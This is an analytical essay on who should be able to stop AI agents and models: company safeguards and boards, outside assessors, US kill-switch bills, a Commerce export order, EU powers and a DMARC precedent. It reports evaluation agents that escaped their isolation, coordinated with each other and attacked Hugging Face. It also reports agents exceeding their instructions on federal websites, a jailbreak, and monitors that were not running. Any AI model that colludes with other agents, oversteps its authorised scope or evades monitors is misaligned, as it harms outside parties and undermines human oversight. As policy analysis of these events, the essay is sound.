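A developer did not authorise the manufacturer's agent and does not know what machine parts cost this month. Its claim to authority comes from the number of agents it can affect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that providers of general-purpose models arguably have far more leverage over misuse than the companies deploying agents, because they decide when to release a capability and who gets access to it. But the paper also says that once a developer has granted access, release controls give it no leverage over how customers build the model into agents or how those agents behave.

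A developer can recover some of that leverage by monitoring the model while it runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the reasoning and actions of Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

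OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the manufacturer's agent ran on Astra, OpenAI could halt a $240,000 order that the manufacturer, the marketplace and the supplier all wanted. The purchasing manager could not reverse the halt, because the manager's override works only on the manufacturer's gateway.

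This power can also be too coarse for the problem. In June 2026, a US government order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company could not sort its users by nationality and, according to Perez, withdrew the models from everyone.

Still, a developer can spot an attack that no single operator would recognise. A hijacking method that appears once in each of a thousand companies' logs looks insignificant to each company, but the developer may see all thousand cases. This is a good reason to let developers block actions that show clear signs of hijacking by default, but a much weaker reason to let them judge whether a company is paying too much for parts.

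### Who can stop work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers also decide when safeguards may block their own research, where failing to block can have much larger consequences. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

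Management therefore normally decides, and the committee is the main internal check. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it said that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, reports that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved this role. The committee, which is part of the nonprofit that oversees the company, can require safeguards, including a halt to a release.

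Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, described the power more modestly to Fortune (2025), saying that the committee could "request delays of model releases". Kolter later testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had pushed back. Other delays followed when it asked for more data. The power has evidently had some effect, but management has not yet refused a request, so it is unclear whether the committee can order a delay or only ask for one.

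Not For Private Gain raises several doubts about the committee's independence. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements required OpenAI to name a second director who served only the nonprofit, and to do so within a year of the restructuring. Ten months in, it had not named one. A committee like this can stop a release that management submits for review, but it may never hear about an experiment that goes wrong outside that process.

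Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

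A serious argument for the change is that if a rival will build the same model anyway, a company that pauses may lose influence without making anybody safer. But a company is also most tempted to continue when it faces competitive pressure, so the new policy removes the promise in the cases where outsiders would most want to rely on it.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August 2026 that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. At the end of the month it announced that it had nonetheless halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A company can evidently stop part of its work without a binding promise to do so, but outsiders can't plan around such a decision.

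### Does self-interest keep companies from blocking?

The main objection to leaving the authority with companies is that stopping an agent or a training run costs them money immediately, while other people may bear the harm if it continues. This objection is weak for the $310,000 order, where the manufacturer itself would be overspending, but much stronger when the harm would fall on someone with no connection to the company.

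The best-documented test of company control is what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". It also reports that agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and that OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack.

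Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI took a week to realise that the agents were its own, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Being able to act within seconds helps an operator little if it doesn't know that its agent is misbehaving.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says retrospective testing suggests that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. But *Not For Private Gain* quotes the company as saying that the monitors that read its agents' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Researchers have a good reason to relax some safeguards when they measure dangerous abilities, because otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards, but that doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the agents. OpenAI used its authority over its own agents to run them with weaker safeguards than its customers'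 agents had, and another company suffered the consequences.

OpenAI then restricted its own work considerably. It paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that it stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face attack and this evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Its largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

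Another pause followed in late September, after OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions on US federal government websites, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, cites the shelved release as part of how the company handles such risks.

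So developers do sometimes stop their own work, but OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its rules. OpenAI was supposed to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the Critical threshold, because the framework did not yet say which safeguards such a model would need. On 1 September, without having published an update, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that the model's safeguards were sufficient under that same framework. Its engineers may well have been right, but outsiders had no standard against which to check their judgement.

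The pauses are also a biased sample of OpenAI's decisions, because companies announce pauses but rarely disclose rejected proposals to pause. The advice of 27 June became public only because the evaluation ended in an attack on another company.

Perez offers evidence from beyond OpenAI. He had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol he fixed in advance, and he kept 1,213 of them. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. That figure is a poor guide to how often operators fail to act in general, because a harm that somebody prevents is less likely to appear in a collection of incidents. The cases where a stop was possible but absent are more useful. In those, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, but mostly technical for agentic systems. Giving operators clearer authority over agents would therefore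 not be enough if the agents remained hard to stop.

In November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced Control Room, a tool to "track and stop AI workloads". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety. A tool can't fix such a culture, though no court has yet tested his claims.

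### Can an outsider compel a stop?

Defenders of company authority reply that outsiders keep the company honest. The protection this gives depends on whether outsiders can make the company block an action or can only report that it should have.

Liability puts financial pressure on companies. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the directive gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the damage, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This raises the expected cost of leaving a safeguard in advisory mode. But injured people can't switch on blocking themselves, and they can only sue after the harm. They also need to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it.

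California's SB 53 instead exposes a developer to penalties if it breaks its own published safety framework. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with that law and the EU's code of practice, and that this framework is weaker than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The new framework omits the commitment to stop further development at the Critical threshold. It also mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were under internal evaluation. Penalising companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less, unless the law also sets a minimum.

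Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and the Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". An auditor can tell a signatory that its safeguard should be blocking actions, but the accord gives the auditor no legal power to enforce this.

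Embedded evaluators work inside a company and get a closer view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment with "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises all four.

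| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
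| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the insides of models | Serves mainly OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

The assessors get less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor would probably look in those messages for a decision like the one on 27 June. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

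Employees may have their own reasons to be careful about what they tell outside assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on confidential information. The Insider reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had attributed his dismissal to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety or to speaking out. Whichever account is right, employees now have to wonder what they are allowed to tell an assessor.

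The assessors have real rights to publish. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under them, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

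Good reports can change what a company does, and the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can learn a lot quickly. Its three researchers spent six days on site and, according to Mother Jones, had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose work was often wrong or hard to follow. The researchers still helped to establish how many agents took part in the attack, and four months should allow a more careful investigation.

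But if Apollo reported in its second month that a model was evading its monitors, OpenAI's leadership would still decide whether to continue the training run. The Safety and Security Committee may be able to overrule them on a release, though it has few people to look for problems. OpenAI could improve both arrangements by letting assessors take urgent findings straight to the committee, and by stating publicly that management must obey a committee order to halt. Perez would go further and give independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence needed to justify a stop, which would require a law.

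### The other thirty-nine companies

Even an honest operator can claim authority only over agents it authorised. The manufacturer may block its own agent's orders at 14:00 and lift the block at 14:10, and no other company has grounds to object unless the change breaks a contract or causes harm. The manufacturer cannot claim the same authority over agents belonging to the other 39 companies on the marketplace.

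A developer's authority crosses company lines, but it covers only the agents that run on its own hosted model.

The marketplace controls the gateway that all forty share. Kroehl accepts that whoever runs a closed space can set and enforce its house rules, and the companies agreed to some rules when they joined. But the marketplace lacks the operator's main qualifications, because it didn't authorise any of the agents and doesn't know why an order is unusually large. If it earns a commission on each sale, it also has a reason to prefer advisory mode. Suppose a competitor's agent is about to exceed its own limit and buy the last of the parts that the manufacturer needs. The manufacturer would want the shared safeguard to block that order, and the competitor would want it only to advise. Neither company's authority over its own agent settles whether the safeguard should block the order.

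## Should a government hold the authority?

A government has no sale to lose, unlike the marketplace and the forty companies on it. It can also act for people who are not party to the contract, such as the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list, or Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluation.

Competition strengthens the case for government authority, because a law can stop every competitor within its reach at once. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a competitor is close behind. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who thinks companies lack the incentive to use even a kill switch that is trivial to build, because a shutdown loses them business.

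Governments also have to answer for their decisions. A court can overturn an order, voters can remove the officials who gave it, and investigators can subpoena documents that OpenAI's embedded assessors have to ask for. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development to pause. That suggests the public wants somebody to act, but it doesn't establish who should. Klaassen and Frazier also warn that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

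Some developers want the state to have this power too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said qualified third parties should be required to test models, and the government should be able to block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risks. Two days later, the government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models without any such tests.

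### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) names the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as the sender. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest and most powerful models, unless the company obtained a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

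Commerce kept the letter secret, but Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this letter's application of export law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model.

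The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela (15 C.F.R. § 744.22), and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The regulation fits the order badly, because the order covered foreigners from every country and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

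David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's fullest public justification, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's protections. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the flaw could help make a cyberweapon work, and he presented the order as a reluctant last resort.

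Anthropic gave a very different account. It said a tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. The government had known about them before Fable's release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and that on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) counts 18 days from the order until the public regained access to Fable.

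A lawsuit might not have ended the ban any sooner. The Export Control Reform Act exempts actions taken under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, but a company can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### A power without a standard

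Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the government's legal theory plausible but the facts unclear. The scope of the government's power depends on what counts as the export. The clearest case is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so restricting access to the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include researchers it needed to fix the flaw.

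Commerce could instead treat dangerous answers as exports, since its rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled products. To justify banning all foreign use on that basis, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical. The Commerce Department said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously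 reconstruct the code from the program.

Rozenshtein's main complaint is that no standard governed the decision, which would be true even if the decision had a sound legal basis. Sacks says a company had refused to fix a dangerous flaw, which would have given the government reason to act quickly, while Anthropic says an attacker who lost Fable could get similar help from GPT-5.5. Even if both sides agreed on the facts, nobody could say whether the flaw was serious enough to justify the decision, because Commerce had not published a threshold. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set one, along with a defined process. Rasser adds that the government lacks both a trusted way to evaluate models and remedies in proportion to the problems it finds.

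Because the dispute was about a safeguard, a proportionate remedy might have been for the government to require Anthropic to block the affected type of request until it had fixed the flaw, even if the model wrongly refused more requests. Cybersecurity researchers would have lost some legitimate help, but everyone else could have kept using the model.

### What Congress and California have proposed

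Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices, and the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. Four kinds of event would qualify:

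- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which includes a system getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead let developers decide when to use a kill switch, which it would require in any advanced model sold in the United States, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

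California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that required a state agency to convene experts. They would recommend how to create a kill switch for the most capable models and how independent organisations could keep checking that it worked (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The order gave no official the power to stop a model. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

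The resulting report appeared in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a power for state officials to halt a model immediately. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the state's emergency office would have to investigate the incident after each order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system.

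| Proposal | Who may order what | On what finding | For how long | With what review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary may order anything from restrictions to a shutdown | A covered incident has occurred | No limit in the bill | The company may petition the Secretary within 48 hours and a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company may shut down its own model | The company decides | The company decides | There is no government order to review |
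| California's September order | Nobody may order a shutdown | None | Experts had until 16 November to report | The legislature decides what to adopt |
| California's November recommendations | State officials may halt a model | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | Until the imminent danger has passed | The developer may go to court and seek an injunction, but the order takes effect at once |

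None of these proposals had become law by late November. Hall reported in mid-September that the House bill was still in committee. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track his bill by unanimous consent. Republican senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked the request but did not defeat the bill. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and wants it passed before he leaves office. California legislators return on 7 December.

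Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that on 19 November three members of the House released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would create emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The phrase leaves officials to judge what counts as serious, much as the June order did.

### How the House bill would work in practice

The House bill partly addresses Rozenshtein's complaint by requiring the Secretary to find that a listed event had occurred. Based on the public facts, the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. A tester had shown that Fable could help an attacker, but nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model out of control.

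Requiring an incident first protects companies from speculative orders, but the Secretary may have to wait until damage has occurred. California's recommended trigger, an imminent catastrophe, would let officials act earlier on weaker evidence.

The bill might also fail to cover the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", and the attack began during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company's systems, while OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was a test that went wrong. Congress could settle this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

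The definition is otherwise very broad. Loss of control includes a system pursuing any goal, however minor, that its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a trivial incident should not lead to a shutdown, but the Secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

A company that objected to an order would have to keep obeying it while it appealed. The Secretary, whose office issued the order, would have five days to answer the company's petition, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that petitioned at the 48-hour deadline could therefore spend a week under the order before its petition was decided. The bill would let the company go to the appeals court but sets no deadline for the court to rule.

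Only the developer could use this process. The manufacturer whose purchasing agent stopped working would be entitled to a notice, where practicable, but could not petition the Secretary. The developer might have little interest in arguing the manufacturer's case, especially if it was negotiating with the government over something else.

The order would also have no expiry date. A short time limit would force the Secretary to justify the order again with newer evidence, and the bill could easily include one. California's recommendation that officials withdraw an order when the danger has passed is better than nothing, but the officials who imposed the order would presumably decide when the danger had passed.

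Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. For a developer that earns more than that from one model, paying the penalty could cost less than a long shutdown. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene. For the richest developers, that would probably matter more than the penalty.

### Europe, Britain and the White House

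The European Commission already has a power of this kind. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which companies adapt for many different tasks. Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before asking for measures against a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern about harm on a European scale.

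The Commission requests these measures under Article 93, but it can fine a provider that ignores a request. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review it. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding.

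This process fits the June dispute better than export law does. After an evaluation, the Commission could ask a developer to make a particular safeguard block one kind of request while the model keeps running. But the evaluation and dialogue take time, so the process is better suited to a persistent weakness than to an attack in progress.

The UK government has so far refused to take a comparable power. President Trump also opposes new regulation. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in September he dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and urged American companies to stay ahead of China. Newsom said he signed California's order because the federal government had not acted.

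Trump's opposition is hard to reconcile with the June order from his own Commerce Secretary. A separate executive order that month set up a 30-day period in which developers could share their most advanced models with the government, but participation is voluntary, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy. An administration that rejects general rules can still intervene, but Just Security points out that private orders to individual companies may then be its only means of doing so.

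### Could officials misuse the power?

The June order is the obvious evidence that they could. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was still fighting that decision in court when the Commerce letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then publicly celebrated the letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves that Commerce acted for political reasons. But a government needs unusually good evidence to single out a company it is already fighting, and Commerce did not publish any.

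R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government can now switch off an American laboratory whenever anyone claims to have found one. The June claim reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Amazon presumably had little wish to hurt Anthropic, but a future claim might come from a direct competitor.

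Supporters of a state power can reply that rejecting new legislation would not remove the existing power. Commerce has already used export law to remove a model from the market, and a statute would at least require a finding and provide an appeal. This is a good argument for legislation, but it only partly supports the House bill, which leaves the export rules unchanged. An official who could not establish a covered incident could still send another "is informed" letter. Congress would have to end that use of the export rules or apply the same standards to it.

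Independent evidence would also make favouritism harder. California's report recommends licensed verification organisations that test models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. But Rif Saurous, of the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. The report suggests that the state consider assigning the auditors itself, which would remove that pressure but give officials more influence over who gathers the evidence.

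### Attackers, outages and borders

Computer Weekly quotes a critic of the House bill who warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract attackers, who could steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, so someone who hacked the department could not switch models off directly. The company would carry out each order, and its staff could first check that the order was real.

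That check is worth the delay. Developers can already stop the models they host, so the main new danger is a forged order, which a company can guard against by calling the department back on a number it already has. DW, the German broadcaster, points out that the arrangement still relies on profit-seeking companies to cooperate. To avoid relying on them, a government would need its own connection to their systems, which would be a far more attractive target.

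Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require a new message from the authorities every minute and stop working without one. Because this design is fail-closed, anyone who jammed the messages could halt every computer that depended on them, without having to forge one.

A shutdown can do a lot of damage even when the right people order it. The June order cut off researchers and businesses in allied countries. CEPA says it also hurt people who defend computer systems, though the government meant to prevent cyberattacks. In the Senate, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Some of that software may run on a general-purpose model, and an order against the model could then interrupt the software whether or not it had its own switch.

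The House bill addresses this risk fairly seriously by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving services to an earlier version. An earlier version would help the forty marketplace companies only if their agents worked with it. The companies would need to test that beforehand, and a government can't do it for them during an emergency.

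A government's legal power also stops at its border. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, though they think the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition. Computer Weekly's critic adds that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no American order can reach. The June order was therefore too broad, because it cut off a company in Berlin that had done nothing wrong, and too narrow, because an attacker with a downloaded model could carry on.

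This objection is weaker for accidents than for crime. Vermeer thinks that a global shutdown would be almost impossible but that local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and an order to that company could have stopped them if officials had known about the attack in time.

A government almost certainly would not have known about the attack in time to stop it. The House bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August. California's report recommends cutting the state's own deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, which would have made the report due on 22 July, still after the attack had ended. A government is therefore poorly placed to decide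 whether to block a particular action, though it is much better placed to decide in advance which safeguards should block actions.

### A deadline for rejecting forged email

The US government has done this before with its own email. Criminals can easily forge a sender's address and pretend to write from a government agency. A standard called DMARC lets a domain's owner publish an instruction to receiving servers for messages that claim to come from the domain but fail an authentication check. "None" means deliver the message as usual, though the owner can collect reports of failures. "Quarantine" means mark it as suspicious, and "reject" means refuse it. "None" corresponds to advisory mode in an AI safeguard, and "reject" to blocking mode.

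On 16 October 2017, the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01. It gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to publish at least a "none" policy for their main domains and start collecting reports, and a year to move to "reject". The directive did not cover national security systems or certain systems run by the military and intelligence agencies.

The months in between gave agencies time to find their false alarms. An agency might discover, for instance, that a contractor sent its newsletters from servers that failed the check, and fix the contractor's settings before "reject" blocked the newsletters. The department decided when blocking would begin, but each agency's staff, who knew which messages were real, made the blocking safe.

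By industry counts, roughly three-quarters of the domains were at "reject" by the October 2018 deadline, up from a small minority a year earlier. The department had no power to fine agencies that were late. Even where agencies had prepared well, some legitimate messages remained at risk, because forwarding services and mailing lists can alter a message so that it fails the check.

A safeguard can block legitimate use when nobody is available to maintain it, as happened under another part of the same directive. It required agencies to encrypt connections to their websites and use a setting that stops visitors from clicking past a certificate error. During the government shutdown that began in December 2018, dozens of agency certificates expired. Browsers then blocked some of the affected sites, although nobody had attacked them.

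The precedent is close, but its conditions were favourable. The rule was mechanical, the standard already existed, and the government was ordering its own agencies. A deadline could work similarly for a spending cap, but for a rule that requires judgement, a fixed date could force the safeguard to start blocking while most of its refusals were still wrong.

Applying such a deadline to private companies would require a new law. The House bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model, but it would not require safeguards to block actions before an incident. California's recommendations come closer. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). One of those standards could list the rules a safeguard must enforce and the date when it must start blocking actions.

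## How can the authority outlast one person, one ledger or one running service?

A law or contract can name who decides when a safeguard starts blocking actions, but the safeguard may be needed for longer than that holder lasts. Kroehl argues that a person, a single ledger and a single running copy of a service will each fail over the years, so none should hold the authority alone. A holder can fail by disappearing, as when a founder dies or a server stops, or by coming under someone else's control.

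### A board that had the power and lost it

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and, according to OpenAI, found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had not expected his dismissal to destabilise the company.

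But the directors did not control the employees the company depended on. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered to take Altman and other staff into a new subsidiary, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and described the hiring plans as a contingency (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*), but the offer put pressure on the board even without a demand.

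Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman when he voted to remove him, but he then voted to reinstate him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Sutskever's explanation that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

Much of this came out as testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The witnesses had reputations to protect, and Sutskever had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. But the letter and the order of events don't depend on anyone's memory.

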